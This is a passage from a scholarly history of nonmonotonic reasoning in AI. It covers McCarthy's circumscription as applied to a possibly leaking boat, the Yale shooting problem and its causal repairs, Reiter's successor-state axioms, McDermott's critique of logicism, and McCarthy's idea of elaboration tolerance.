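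Someone has to choose, for each theory, what to circumscribe and what may vary. McCarthy proposed recording these choices in a separate "policy" database, but called the idea somewhat unsatisfactory, partly because every new kind of bird would have to be added to it. He had also hoped that it would be enough to minimize the abnormality predicate Ab and let everything else vary. While finishing the draft, he found a small set of axioms about Tweety for which this left open whether Tweety flies, because Tweety could be abnormal either as a thing or as a canary. Prioritized circumscription gives the right answer by minimizing some kinds of abnormality before others, but he had no general method for stating the priorities.

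The same abnormality predicate was supposed to solve the frame problem, using axioms under which an object keeps its location through an event unless something is abnormal. The Yale shooting problem soon showed that minimizing abnormality across a sequence of actions can lead to wrong conclusions. The boat example raises different difficulties, which arise within a single situation.

### A boat that may leak

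Take a theory with three sentences. Ab here concerns only a boat's fitness for crossing, so no aspects are needed.

```
1.  for all x:  Boat(x) ∧ ¬Ab(x)   →  Usable(x)
2.  for all x:  Boat(x) ∧ Leaks(x) →  Ab(x)
3.  Boat(B)
```

There are eight ways to answer yes or no to the questions whether B leaks, is abnormal and is usable. The axioms exclude three of them and leave five:

```
       Leaks(B)   Ab(B)   Usable(B)
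  a      no         no       yes
  b      no         yes      yes
  c      no         yes      no
  d      yes        yes      yes
  e      yes        yes      no
```

In ordinary logic we cannot conclude whether B is usable, because it is usable in some of these cases and not in others. If we minimize Ab and let Usable and Leaks vary, we can compare every case with every other, and only case a has no abnormality. Circumscription therefore keeps only case a, in which B is not abnormal, does not leak, and is usable, so the rower can plan to row.

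Adding the sentence Leaks(B) rules out cases a, b and c. B is abnormal in both remaining cases, d and e, so neither is smaller than the other, and the theory no longer implies that B is usable, although sentences 1 to 3 are unchanged. Nor does it imply that B is unusable, and a leaking boat may still be usable if the rower bails. To conclude that B is unusable, one can follow McCarthy's treatment of ostriches and add a rule that leaking boats are normally unusable, with a separate abnormality for those that get across anyway.

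If Leaks is held fixed in the three original sentences, circumscription compares only cases that agree on whether B leaks. Among those without a leak, case a is minimal. Among those with a leak, B is abnormal in both d and e, and both are minimal. Since all three cases remain, it follows only that B is usable or leaks. To conclude that B is usable, the rower must first prove that it has no leak. This brings back the list of qualifications, with one item for now, and the list would grow with each further sentence about what can make a boat abnormal. If Usable is also fixed, as in the 1980 definition, case c remains too, in which B is unusable for no stated reason, and not even "usable or leaks" follows.

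So a modeller who adds a new obstacle must write a sentence such as "a boat with a cracked rowlock is Ab", which leaves the old sentences alone, and also add "cracked rowlock" to the list of predicates that may vary. If he forgets the second step, the theory stops supporting plans to row until the rowlocks are proved sound. McCarthy noticed that the list was awkward, and he later made this kind of difficulty a subject in itself under the name of elaboration tolerance.

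Letting Leaks vary also has a drawback, because these three sentences alone then imply that no boat anywhere leaks. McCarthy pointed out the same fault in his bird theory, which may imply that ostriches do not exist if nobody mentions one. He suggested limiting the minimization to things that are present.

### A cause that no axiom mentions

The theory includes the leak that the dunce suggested, but it doesn't mention a cracked rowlock. Suppose the rower sets out in boat B, which has a cracked rowlock, and fails to get across. He then adds what he has learned, ¬Usable(B), to the theory.

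The theory remains consistent. By sentence 1, a boat that is not abnormal is usable, so B, which is not usable, is abnormal. Cases c (no leak) and e (a leak) remain, and both are minimal. A list of requirements for rowing, read as a guarantee, would contradict what happened. Here Ab(B) marks B as an exception, and the rule still holds for other boats. If the rower inspects the hull and adds ¬Leaks(B), only case c is left, and the theory implies that something other than a leak is wrong with the boat. That is very close to the sentence McCarthy challenged others to express.

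But the theory has no word for rowlocks, so it cannot imply that one is cracked. No choice of Φ helps, because the reasoner must build Φ from the existing vocabulary. The theory also has no repair action that would make B normal again, and it gives no reason to inspect one part of the boat before another.

Another problem arises if boat B failed because the river is in flood. Suppose a second boat, C, lies beside B. Nothing in the facts makes C abnormal, so circumscription concludes that C is usable. If C also fails, it concludes the same about a third boat. Each failure adds one exception but does not lower confidence in the next boat. A person would suspect after two failures that the trouble is not in the boats. The theory can express that suspicion only if someone has already included an abnormality that belongs to the river.

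McCarthy observes that the results of circumscription depend on the choice of predicates. The same facts about blocks can be written with "on", with "above", or with heights and positions, and circumscription will give different conclusions for each. He compares the choice to choosing coordinates in physics, and suggests that the best predicates may be those that allow the most useful circumscriptions. The comparison slightly understates the problem, since a change of coordinates does not change what a physicist predicts.

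### Puzzles and river banks

In his 1980 paper, McCarthy returns to the man on the river bank and the reader of the puzzle, and describes the difference between them in terms of circumscription. The reader can use circumscription as a rule of inference because, by convention, the text and common knowledge supply everything there is. For the man on the bank, the absence of a bridge is only a hypothesis, so circumscription is "a rule of conjecture".

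The 1985 draft gives a good example of the convention. If I hire you to build a bird cage and you leave off the top, I can refuse to pay, even though I never said that my bird could fly. If you include a top and I complain that you wasted money because my bird is a penguin, the judge will side with you, since I should have said so. McCarthy adds that the convention would still be correct, if inefficient, in a world where most of the birds people talk about cannot fly. It settles who has to mention what, so it doesn't depend on how common flying birds are. The puzzle reader likewise dismisses the bridge by convention, not because bridges are rare. That convention doesn't apply on a real river bank, where nobody has agreed to mention a bridge if there is one.

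A plan made by circumscribing some facts rests on a conjecture. In his 1980 paper, McCarthy says a program might carry out such a plan immediately or, more cautiously, look for additional facts that could change it. He does not choose between these, and says only that the program will need domain-specific heuristics for deciding which circumscriptions to make and when to take them back.

McCarthy considered the choice further in a private note, *Some remarks suggested by work on circumscription but not about it* (1980). Here the planner starts with the goal of getting to a village, finds the river in the way, and decides to go by boat. At this level of detail, having a boat is enough to plan on using it. More obstacles appear as the planner fills in the plan. The boat holds only two, so the party must cross in relays, and the cannibals then become a danger, which the familiar sequence of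 crossings avoids. The possibility of a leak comes up only after that. McCarthy suggests that the planner is justified in stopping there because it has no further information, as is normal for someone who is not at the scene. It can fill in the details once it can see the boat. He adds that it is not obvious when to stop planning and go to the boat.

The note sensibly treats inspection as part of carrying out a plan, but circumscription does not determine when to inspect. The sentence ¬Ab(B) is the same whether the rower has checked every plank or has never seen the boat. McCarthy did have a way to track which conclusions are guesses. He checked the proof about birds with EKL, an interactive theorem prover by Jussi Ketonen. EKL could not perform a circumscription, so McCarthy entered the result as an assumption on line 4. The program then marked the later lines that depended on it, including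 the final line, which states that the things that fly are the birds that aren't ostriches. He thought this appropriate for a conjecture. If a guess turns out to be wrong, a program can at least use such marks to find the other conclusions that depended on it.

### The case for and against probabilities

People suggested to McCarthy a much simpler answer to the dunce, that a bridge is improbable. McCarthy objected in 1980 that people settle on the normal reading before they think of any sample space. He also argued that a situation with these cannibals and their peculiar habits has no sensible probability, so it is hard to take seriously the probability of a bridge given that situation.

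McCarthy's 1985 draft is more conciliatory toward probability. It lists seven uses of nonmonotonic reasoning, one of which is to express probabilities in a very streamlined way when the numbers are unobtainable. Used this way, circumscription distinguishes only three sizes of probability: infinitesimally small, infinitesimally close to one, and everything in between. The probability that a bird cannot fly is infinitesimal, as is the probability that a penguin can. McCarthy says that finite probabilities would be fine if one had the numbers. He grants that circumscription cannot weigh evidence and suits cases where the information allows a snap decision. But he maintains that it has the advantage of handling new cases without changes to the axioms, so it needs no fixed space of all possibilities.

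Defenders of probability had good answers to part of this. Cheeseman's *In Defense of Probability* stresses that a proposition has a probability only relative to the evidence, and that new evidence will generally change it. Withdrawing a conclusion therefore requires no new rule of reasoning. The rower can, without contradiction, put the probability that a boat gets him across at 0.95, and at 0.1 given that it leaks.

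Pearl's *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* (1988) makes the case for probability at the greatest length. It presents probability as a language for partial belief that can unify several approaches, including nonmonotonic logic. In a probabilistic account, the missing five per cent in the rower's estimate covers every exception he has not listed. Pearl also interprets rules like "boats are usable" through ε-semantics, which requires the probability of the conclusion given the condition to be within ε of one, however small ε is. This makes precise what McCarthy had said about infinitesimals without going into detail.

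A single probability of failure supports conclusions that Ab cannot, although it doesn't identify what the rower should repair. The puzzle takes eleven crossings. If each succeeds with probability 0.95, independently of the others, all eleven succeed with probability 0.95 to the eleventh power, or about 0.57, so a long walk to a bridge may be the better plan. Circumscription concludes that all eleven succeed and, like the "probably" operator of 1969, doesn't reduce confidence as the crossings add up. Probabilities also help explain a failure. If leaks account for two percentage points of the five per cent failure rate, the chance that the boat leaks rises to two in five once it fails, which makes the hull worth inspecting. The circumscribed theory leaves open whether the boat leaks.

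McCarthy's strongest point is that the logical theory is easier to revise. If the rower discovers that the rowlocks are cracked, he adds a sentence and an entry on a list. With probabilities, he needs a figure for cracked rowlocks, and he has to work out how much of the three per cent they account for and whether the original estimate included them at all. McCarthy is also right about conventions, since no estimate of how common bridges are explains why the reader of a puzzle may ignore them. But a rower who will actually carry out the plan needs to know how far to trust it, and circumscription doesn't provide that. If the cause of failure is outside the vocabulary, the two methods treat it in much the same way, one as "abnormal" and the other as "everything else".

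### What it costs to jump to a conclusion

People jump to conclusions partly to save effort, but for a computer circumscription is harder than ordinary deduction. The 1986 definition quantifies over all alternatives to a predicate, so it needs second-order logic, which is sometimes unavoidable. In the 1980 paper, McCarthy circumscribes "is a natural number" in the facts that 0 is a natural number and that the successor of any natural number is also a natural number. The result is essentially the principle of mathematical induction, and he notes in the later draft that no first-order formula is equivalent to it.

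Many cases are simpler. McCarthy calls a circumscription collapsible if it reduces to a first-order formula, as it does for a theory that has no functions and only predicates of a single object, like the three sentences about B. For those sentences, circumscription only adds that nothing is abnormal. Someone still has to find the right substitution for the predicates. For the birds, McCarthy found it by what he calls wishful thinking, writing down the answer he wanted and having EKL confirm that it worked. The proof took 21 steps for five facts about birds and ostriches. He reported that no reasoning or problem-solving program yet used circumscription, and that the reasoning would have to become much more automatic to be practical.

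Reasoning under circumscription is harder than ordinary deduction, even when only finitely many yes-or-no questions are involved. In ordinary logic, a conclusion does not follow if there is a counterexample, an assignment of yes and no answers that fits the known facts and makes the conclusion false. Finding one may take a long search, but checking it is quick. Under circumscription the counterexample must also be minimal, and checking that means ruling out every smaller assignment that fits the facts, which may take another long search. *Propositional Circumscription and Extended Closed-World Reasoning Are PI-P2-Complete* (Eiter and Gottlob, 1993) proved that this problem is among the hardest in Π2P, the class of problems with one search nested inside another in this way. Π2P is one level above the class that contains ordinary deduction.

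This result describes the worst case, and a modeller can avoid it by restricting the kinds of sentences the theory may contain. Nordh proved that the restricted forms of the problem fall into three groups: those as hard as the general problem, those as hard as ordinary deduction, and those solvable in polynomial time. Adding an obstacle to a theory of boats gives the search more assignments to consider, and the new sentence may also move the theory from an easy group into a hard one.

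## 1986–2001: wrong conclusions from circumscription and the causal repairs

In 1985 McCarthy received the first award for research excellence from the field's main international conference, and he spoke in Los Angeles on "The Easiest Unsolved AI Problems". He warned that the problems he had chosen were neither easy nor sharply defined. But McCarthy (1985) called the frame problem "substantially solved", though he added that he would not be surprised if it recurred. He said the same of the qualification problem with a little less confidence.

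He was short of time by then and rushed through the slide on what he called the alleged solution. A block stays where it was after an event unless something is abnormal, and it keeps its color unless something is abnormal. Further sentences describe when things are abnormal, and circumscription minimizes the abnormalities. He worried that, although an axiom that dead birds do not fly is easy to add, it would be better to derive this from a general rule that dead animals do not carry on their normal activities, which he found hard to do without letting in "sneak possibilities".

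### Load, wait, shoot

Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, found a sneak possibility in a story with one person, one gun and three events. They worked at Yale, and the story became known as the Yale shooting problem. Its axioms, with the names slightly changed, are:

```
1.  holds(Alive, S0)
2.  for all s:        holds(Loaded, result(Load, s))
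3.  for all s:        holds(Loaded, s)  →  Ab(Alive, Shoot, s)

∧ holds(Dead, result(Shoot, s))
4.  for all f, e, s:  holds(f, s) ∧ ¬Ab(f, e, s)  →  holds(f, result(e, s))
```

Ab(f, e, s) means that something about event e in situation s makes the fact f stop holding. Axiom 4 is McCarthy's slide in one line, and it replaces all the separate sentences about what an event leaves alone. Now somebody loads the gun, waits for a while, and shoots:

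```
S1 = result(Load, S0)     S2 = result(Wait, S1)     S3 = result(Shoot, S2)
```

No axiom mentions waiting, because nothing of interest happens during it, so everything true before the wait should be true after it. Ordinary logic yields only that the person is alive in S0 and that the gun is loaded in S1. Circumscribing Ab ought to add that the gun is still loaded in S2 and that the person is dead in S3. But two models turn out to be minimal:

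```
                  S0        S1               S2                   S3
Shooting model    alive     alive, loaded    alive, loaded        dead, loaded
Unloading model   alive     alive, loaded    alive, not loaded    alive, not loaded

Abnormal in the shooting model:    Alive, with respect to Shoot in S2
Abnormal in the unloading model:   Loaded, with respect to Wait in S1
```

This argument counts only abnormalities in the three events that take place. If the gun is loaded in S2, axiom 3 makes the shot abnormal for Alive. If it is not, the gun was loaded in S1 and became unloaded, so by axiom 4 the wait was abnormal for Loaded. Every model therefore has at least one of these two abnormalities. Each of the two models above has exactly one, so both are minimal. Circumscription keeps both models, so we cannot conclude whether the person is alive or dead in S3.

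Hanks and McDermott explain the unwanted model by the order in which a reasoner makes assumptions. A reasoner who works forward from S0 assumes that loading and waiting are normal, finds the gun loaded in S2, and must conclude that the shot is abnormal. One who works backward from S3 assumes that the shot was normal, infers that the gun was not loaded in S2, and must conclude that the wait was abnormal.

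Hanks and McDermott contrast the shooting story with a case in which two rules conflict. Quakers are normally pacifists, Republicans normally are not, and Nixon was both, so circumscription rightly leaves open whether he was a pacifist. In a letter and notes to them, *Notes on "Temporal Reasoning and Default Logics"* (1986), McCarthy objected to the claim that circumscription needs a single minimal model. He pointed out that if Republicans are also normally conservative, we can still conclude by circumscription that Nixon was conservative, even though his pacifism remains open. That is a fair answer about Nixon. In the shooting story, though, only one rule is involved and everybody knows what happened, yet circumscription still leaves the outcome open. The definition of a minimal model doesn't distinguish cases where a question should be left open from cases where it should be settled.

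Hanks and McDermott obtained the same two outcomes in Reiter's default logic, whose rules have the form "if it is consistent to assume this, assume it", and in McDermott's own nonmonotonic logic. They also obtained them with a different representation of time, so the result isn't specific to one notation.

The same problem affects the rower. The axioms of 1969 could not prove that he still had the oars after walking to the bank. Suppose we add axiom 4 and minimize Ab. If he keeps the oars, rowing causes two abnormalities, one for his own position and one for the boat's. If he drops the oars on the way, the walk has one extra abnormality, and the rowing has none because it never happens. Neither set of abnormalities contains the other, so both models are minimal and the plan remains unproved. Circumscription compares the sets by inclusion. Comparing them by size would be worse, because it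 would favor the model in which he drops the oars.

### Late abnormalities, and causes

In the unloading model the abnormality comes earlier than it needs to. Yoav Shoham, then also at Yale, proposed chronological minimality, which prefers models in which abnormalities occur as late as possible. The two models agree up to the wait. During the wait the unloading model has an abnormality and the shooting model does not, so chronological minimality prefers the shooting model whatever happens afterwards.

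People project plans forward in this way, and it works well in such cases. Hanks and McDermott note that if several years pass between the wait and the shot, it is reasonable to assume that the gun is no longer loaded, but under the criterion it stays loaded forever. The preference for late changes also gives odd explanations of past events. If the rower moors his boat on Monday and finds it gone on Friday, chronological minimization places the disappearance just before he arrives, the latest possible time, although nothing he knows favors Friday over Tuesday.

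Vladimir Lifschitz proposed pointwise circumscription, which minimizes a predicate one case at a time, in an order that the modeller specifies with a formula. If earlier cases come first, it reproduces the chronological preference. Hanks and McDermott accepted that it handled the example but questioned its benefit. Circumscription had originally been attractive because one simple rule was supposed to minimize correctly in every problem. With pointwise circumscription, the modeller has to know the right answer, find a criterion that gives it, and then write an axiom to express that criterion. As Hanks and McDermott wrote, "the criteria are justifying the axiom rather than the other way around".

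McCarthy had another suggestion in his notes, which was to keep circumscription and revise the axioms, "e.g. by reifying causes", that is, by treating causes as things one can refer to and count. Lifschitz developed a theory on these lines in 1987. Its central idea, reduced to the gun, is that a fact changes only if the event causes the change, and that one minimizes the list of what causes what:

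```
Load   causes  Loaded
Shoot  causes  Dead      (if the gun is loaded)
```

The list states what loading and shooting do in general, without mentioning situations. A model in which the gun becomes unloaded during the wait needs a third entry, "Wait causes not Loaded". The other two entries are still necessary, since shooting a loaded gun kills whether or not anyone ever does it. Adding the third entry therefore doesn't remove another, as it did in the original unloading model, and the list above is the only minimal one. Unlike chronological minimality, this approach needs no preference about time.

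### Actions that constraints forbid

The shooting story concerns what persists, which is the frame problem. For the qualification problem, the simplest treatment in the 1980s was a predicate such as "disabled", which works like Ab. In 1988 Ginsberg and Smith, in *Reasoning About Action II*, argued that this treatment runs into trouble with two blocks. They split the problem into three difficulties. The language may be unable to describe some obstacles, it may be impossible to list all those it can describe, and checking a full list before every action may take too long. They set out to deal with the last two and expressly left the first aside.

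Under a simple rule, an occupied destination disables a move, so block A cannot be moved to where block B stands. But if a rod joins A to B, B moves along and is out of the way by the time A arrives, so the rule needs an exception for connected blocks. If a third block C stands just beyond B, B cannot move along, and the exception needs its own exception. Each rule about what disables a move therefore has to anticipate all the side effects of the move.

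Their remedy relies on constraints that must always hold in a domain, such as that nothing is in two places at once and that no two blocks share a place. For each kind of action, the modeller marks the constraints that can block it. The program sets the marked constraints aside and works out the result of the action, changing as few known facts as the remaining constraints allow. If the result satisfies the marked constraints, the action succeeds. Otherwise, the action fails and the program leaves its description of the world unchanged.

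For moves, the marked constraint is that no two blocks share a place:

```
Move A to where B is             Result with the constraint aside    Verdict
C is on top of B                 A and C share a place               fails
a rod joins A to B               B has moved on                      succeeds
a rod joins A to B, C beyond B   B and C share a place               fails
```

The program must set the constraint aside during the calculation. Otherwise, moving A onto B would push C off B, because removing the fact that C is on B restores consistency just as well as removing the fact that A is on the floor.

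The method costs almost nothing when an action succeeds. To find the result of moving A to place 2, the program already has to look for proofs that A is not at place 2, and to drop a fact from each proof that does not use a marked constraint. Here are the proofs when A, B and C stand at places 1, 2 and 3 and a rod joins A to B:

```
Proof that A is not at 2                               Status
A is at 1, and nothing is in two places                drop "A is at 1"
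the rod would put B at 3, but B is at 2                drop "B is at 2"
B is at 2, and no two blocks share a place (marked)    broken by the last step
the rod would put B at 3, but C is there (marked)      still stands
```

One proof survives, so the move fails, and that proof contains the reason, that C is at 3. This improves on an abnormality predicate, which only records that something is wrong. The modeller also has far less to write. In what Ginsberg and Smith call uniform domains, where every obstacle follows from some constraint, they estimate that explicit lists of obstacles can grow exponentially with the complexity of the domain and that the marks do not.

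They acknowledged several limits. Constraints about places do not help when a bookcase is too heavy to move, although one could add that heavy objects do not move. Whether a constraint blocks an action may also depend on the object. A light television set placed on a ventilation duct might blow away, while a heavy one might make the room stuffy. The constraints also describe the world only at an instant, so they can be used to identify an action that cannot succeed, but not to predict what happens to someone who tries it.

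### The same constraint as obstacle and as side effect

The two constraints about blocks have nearly the same form:

```
x at l  and  l' is another place    →   x not at l'      (nothing is in two places)
x at l  and  z is another block     →   z not at l       (no two blocks share a place)
```

Moving block A has the side effect that A leaves its old position, because nothing can be in two places. The rule that no two blocks can share a place instead creates an obstacle, because A cannot move to where C is. Logic alone does not determine which constraints produce side effects and which produce obstacles. Ginsberg and Smith use an example they credit to McCarthy, a potato in the tailpipe of a car. An engine cannot run with a blocked exhaust, so if someone turns the key, either the engine stays off or the potato flies out. They remark that a potato in the exhaust nozzle of the space shuttle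 would surely not prevent it from taking off.

Fangzhen Lin and Raymond Reiter made this a general point about constraints in 1994, and McIlraith's chained boats are a case of it. The person who writes the theory has to decide, and the mark that Ginsberg and Smith attach to a constraint is one way of recording the decision. The marked constraints also form a list, which is much shorter than the list of obstacles but contains only constraints that somebody has thought of.

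### Thielscher's potato

Thielscher returned to the potato example in *Causality and the Qualification Problem* (1996), using it as a counterexample to minimizing, over a whole story, the abnormal conditions that disqualify actions. In his version, modelled on the Yale shooting problem, someone blocks a car's exhaust with a potato and then tries to start the engine. Either action could fail for an unusual reason. The potato might, for example, be too heavy to lift, and the engine will not start if the exhaust is blocked.

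```
                   Blocking the exhaust      Starting the engine
Expected model     succeeds                  disqualified
Anomalous model    disqualified              succeeds
```

Each model has one disqualified action, so both are minimal. Nobody would conclude from this story that the potato may be too heavy. Thielscher argues that the problem arises because minimization ignores causes. Blocking the exhaust disqualifies starting the engine, but nothing in the story causes any trouble with the potato.

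His remedy is to treat "this action is disqualified" as a fact that can change from one situation to the next. It is false by default at the start and becomes true later only if an action makes it true, directly or through a side effect. The reasoner therefore begins by assuming that both actions are possible. Blocking the exhaust succeeds and, as an effect, disqualifies starting the engine. No second model arises, because after the opening situation the reasoner makes no more assumptions, so it cannot give up one to keep another. By 2001 he had worked the idea out in the fluent calculus, a relative of the situation calculus in ordinary predicate logic, with default rules added.

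Thielscher's account gives a rower who hears that a boy has been throwing potatoes at boats no reason to doubt that boys can throw. If he rows and fails, the reasoner can look for an explanation among the conditions that disqualify rowing, such as a leak that was there from the start. Thielscher also allows for failures that none of the stated conditions explains, which he calls miraculous disqualifications. So if the rowlock cracks and the boat goes nowhere, the theory stays consistent and usable for everything else, but it can only classify the failure as miraculous. The abnormality predicate left the rower in the same position, and the causal machinery doesn't improve on it because it works only with causes that someone has written down.

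Kvarnström and Doherty (2000), in *Tackling the Qualification Problem Using Fluent Dependency Constraints*, also wanted action descriptions for mobile robots that people could write concisely and in modules, and extend incrementally. Their constraints state how a change in one fact depends on others.

### Reiter's complete preconditions

Reiter did without defaults for actions. Part of his solution came from Schubert's *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus* (1990), which describes a room where a man, a robot and a cat are the only possible agents. The man only walks from one place to another, and the robot only carries things. To know whether an object in the room has changed color, we need no axiom about walking and colors. We reason that an object changes color only if somebody paints or dyes it, and that nobody did. Avoiding defaults in this way limits the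 method to what Schubert's title calls "worlds with fully specified actions".

In Reiter's version, which he published in 1991, each action has one sentence stating exactly when it is possible, and each changeable fact has one sentence stating exactly when it is true after an action. For the river, leaving out who acts:

```
Poss(row(x,y), s)  ↔  at(Rower,x,s) ∧ at(Boat,x,s)
                      ∧ has(Rower,Oars,s) ∧ across(x,y)

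If Poss(a, s):
has(Rower, Oars, result(a,s))  ↔  a = pickup(Oars)
                                  ∨ ( has(Rower,Oars,s) ∧ a ≠ drop(Oars) )
```

The double arrow means "if and only if", and Poss means "possible". Walking is neither picking up the oars nor dropping them, so if the rower has the oars before the walk, he has them afterwards. The proof that failed in the opening section now works in ordinary logic. Without minimization, no unwanted minimal model can arise. The number of these sentences grows with the number of actions plus the number of facts, rather than with their product.

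Reiter sets the qualification problem aside by using a double arrow in the sentence for Poss. The left-to-right direction lists four conditions that rowing needs, which is harmless, but the right-to-left direction guarantees that rowing is possible whenever they hold. He knew that this is false of real boats, and he chose to keep the important qualifications and ignore the minor ones. This is a sensible idealization for a planner, and STRIPS operators make more or less the same one implicitly.

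This approach has trouble when a plan fails for a reason the theory doesn't list. Suppose the rower meets all four conditions, but the boat will not move because of the rowlock. If he adds ¬Poss(row(NearBank, FarBank), S2) to the theory, the theory contradicts itself, and every sentence follows from it. An abnormality predicate or one of Thielscher's miracles would have accommodated the same report without contradiction. The rower could keep such reports out of the theory and handle them in another part of his program, but that part would then have to reason about the unlisted conditions. Adding a sentence about rowlocks would not fix the theory either, because he has to rewrite the sentence for Poss.

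### McDermott's case against the programme

Drew McDermott took a broader lesson from the shooting story. Patrick Hayes, McCarthy's coauthor in 1969, had proposed writing down all or most of common-sense knowledge in predicate calculus, and had begun with a formal theory of liquids. McDermott had promoted the project, contributed to it and coauthored a textbook built around it. Reichgelt (1987), summarizing the dispute, lists Hayes, McCarthy, Robert Moore, James Allen, Jerry Hobbs and "indeed Drew McDermott himself" among those who had taken the logicist position. So in "A Critique of Pure Reason", McDermott (1987) reported "with special pain" mostly negative conclusions about the project's past and expected progress. He blamed the premise that much of reasoning is deduction or close to it.

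Nonmonotonic logic mattered to this argument because it was supposed to formalize the reasoning that deduction could not capture. Hanks and McDermott had already written that their result called into question whether any simple extension of classical logic could do so, and that it was time to give up the "wishful thinking" behind the claim that circumscription solves the frame problem.

In January 1986, McCarthy wrote that he was surprised to see such general conclusions drawn from so little evidence. Even if he could see no way to handle the problem in logic, he would suppose that others might. The only way to reach a definite negative conclusion, he wrote, would be to find a general property that the reasoning requires and logical systems lack, as had happened once before with the discovery that nonmonotonicity was needed. But in *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986), he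 also thought Hayes's project was on the wrong track because it based everything on regions of space and time, which he considered an unnecessary burden for most common-sense reasoning about physical things.

Most of the other replies accepted much of McDermott's criticism but disputed what followed from it. In *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, Doyle (1987) largely agreed that most reasoning is not deductive, but objected to McDermott's lament about it. In *On McDermott's First Critique*, Israel (1987) compared McDermott to a disillusioned Communist, conceded that he was too reasonable for the comparison to fit, and wanted to know first what logicism is. In *Searching Beyond Reason*, Bobrow and Stefik (1987) said he sounded like a child who has found out about Santa Claus and hopes that someone will refute the evidence, and they thought he had not gone far enough in describing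 the problems with logic. In a draft reply, *Metacritique of Mcdermott's Critique of Pure Reason*, Carl Hewitt (1986) of MIT called the critique valuable but somewhat superficial.

McCarthy was right on the technical question. Causal theories handle both the gun and the potato, and Reiter's theory handles the gun using only classical logic. The Yale result refuted a particular way of writing axioms, and a persistent axiom writer could get round it. But the objection about criteria and axioms has held up better than the general pessimism. In every repair, someone already knew the right outcome and changed what was minimized until only that outcome remained. When Thielscher tried global minimization on disqualified actions, ten years after the Yale result, it failed in the same way, and he could tell because he already knew what happens to a car with a potato in its exhaust. Circumscription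 was meant to supply sensible conclusions about obstacles that nobody had worked through beforehand. In those cases nobody has the right answer to check against, so a planner that relies on circumscription gets no warning when it makes a mistake like concluding that a gun has unloaded itself.

### Repair or refuse, in 2026

There is still no general way to tell an obstacle from a side effect. *Alternating Abduction and Planning over Temporal Dynamic Knowledge Graphs* (Sharafi and Shahbazi, 2026) is about actions on knowledge graphs, which are collections of facts about named things together with an ontology, a set of general statements about classes and relations. An action deletes some stated facts and inserts others, and an automated reasoner derives everything else. Sharafi and Shahbazi prove that an action's indirect effects are exactly what the updated graph implies, so nobody has to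 list them.

Their planner also handles missing preconditions differently from the older theories. It works under the open-world assumption, and when a plan needs an unknown fact, it explicitly assumes that fact, looks for what would explain it, and tries to plan for that. In their example, Amir wants to enter a laboratory, which requires clearance. No action produces clearance, but the ontology defines it as being trained and having a pass. Training requires that he be qualified, which certification would bring about, so the planner arrives at four steps: certify, train, issue the pass, enter. It draws its assumptions from the expressions in the ontology, the rules and the goal, so, like Reiter's approach, it could not take account of an unlisted rowlock.

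With obstacles, the reasoner only detects that something is wrong. Suppose the ontology makes classes A and B disjoint, the graph contains the fact that some thing is an A, and an action inserts the fact that it is a B. The program reports that the new graph is inconsistent but does not repair it. Sharafi and Shahbazi show that dropping the old fact and refusing the action fit the ontology equally well. They call the choice a domain policy that the ontology cannot supply, and the modeller has to write it into the action's rule, for example by having the rule delete the old fact. If a boat cannot be both moored and under way, and the rower starts rowing a moored boat, a reasoner can establish that the mooring and the crossing exclude each other, but someone who knows the rope has to specify whether it holds.

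## 1983–2010: elaboration tolerance, the demand that a theory accept new facts by addition

In the spring of 1983, while he was still extending circumscription, McCarthy wrote down a related demand that he called elaboration tolerance. People should be able to extend a formal theory to more phenomena by adding sentences, without having to retract old ones or, worse, change what its terms refer to. He found this general statement unclear, so he gave an example. In the usual formal treatment of blocks, moving something is a single step with preconditions and results. People speak that way too, but they also say that some of the sugar spilled while somebody was moving it, and they see no conflict between the two ways of speaking.

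Neither STRIPS nor the situation calculus can represent the sugar spilling during an action, because both go straight from the state before the action to the state after it. To add the spill, a modeller has to replace the single-step action with a process and then revise the sentences that mention the action.

In the same notes McCarthy complained that programmers increasingly spent their time changing existing programs, and that they had to read a program before they could change it. He compared this to educating a human being by brain surgery. People alter each other's behavior by telling each other things, without knowing how the other person's mind is arranged. He thought people could change a program in this way too, as long as the changes referred only to the outside world and never to the program's internal names.

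### Facts that nobody can choose in advance

In *Notes on Elaboration Tolerance*, McCarthy (1988) objected to advice he found in the textbooks of almost every science: first decide which phenomena to take into account and which concepts to use, then build the model. A statistician does this by choosing a sample space, and a logician by choosing predicates and functions. McCarthy argued that programs should eventually decide for themselves what to take into account. The advice also rules out a general database of common-sense knowledge, which has to serve any program that deals with the phenomena in it. By June he had a longer draft, *Notes on Elaboration Tolerance and Reifying Contexts* (1988), which added that in ordinary life the relevant facts "cannot be decided in advance", because an unforeseen event can bring in information that everyone had discarded as irrelevant.

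His example there is a program that plans air travel. The simplest version uses only the official airline guide, with its schedules and prices. If a summit meeting is about to start in Moscow, an experienced travel agent might send the traveler through another city. If the traveler has friends in London, an overnight stop is better there than elsewhere. If he has never flown and will not understand the language where he changes planes, somebody should arrange help. A travel agent can use each of these facts on hearing it, but the program cannot, because it represents only schedules and prices.

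McCarthy's proposed remedy was to treat contexts as objects. The database stores holds(p, c), which means that p is true in context c, instead of the sentence p alone. The context covers what users ordinarily presume about facts and words, such as that penguins can't fly and that "penguin" means a bird, not a brand of cigarettes. Certain operations on a context produce a new one that lacks some of its assumptions. The reader of the river puzzle would reason in a context that assumes there is no bridge, and the man on the bank would move to a context that leaves the question open.

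A program can drop an assumption in this way only if somebody has written it down. McCarthy saw part of this difficulty. He admitted that he was himself proposing to choose a definite language, and he hoped it would prove universal, though he did not say in what sense.

In November McCarthy suggested a better testing ground in *A research problem in elaboration tolerance, facts about visas* (1988). Visas involve no physical skill, and a clerk can know the rules without ever having traveled. People learn about visas after they have learned how travel works, so a theory of travel written without visas in mind should accept need(go(SU), visa), where SU is the Soviet Union, as one more sentence. The program should infer that the visa must be a Soviet one and that the rule is about Americans. McCarthy then found a problem with passports, because has(traveller, passport) may mean that the traveler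 owns a passport or that he is carrying it. A theory with only one predicate for both can't express the familiar case of a traveler who can't board a plane because he left his passport at home.

### Kinds of change

McCarthy presented the best-known version of the idea at a symposium on common sense in January 1998 and kept revising the paper for five years. In *Elaboration Tolerance*, McCarthy (2003) judges a formalism's elaboration tolerance by how conveniently people can revise what they have written in it to cover new phenomena or changed circumstances. The test case is the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, which McCarthy compares to the fruit flies of genetics. Solving this one puzzle proves little, since in the extreme case a program could simply print the answer. McCarthy therefore demands a program that solves a set of variants using general knowledge of rivers and boats that is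 not tailored to the puzzle.

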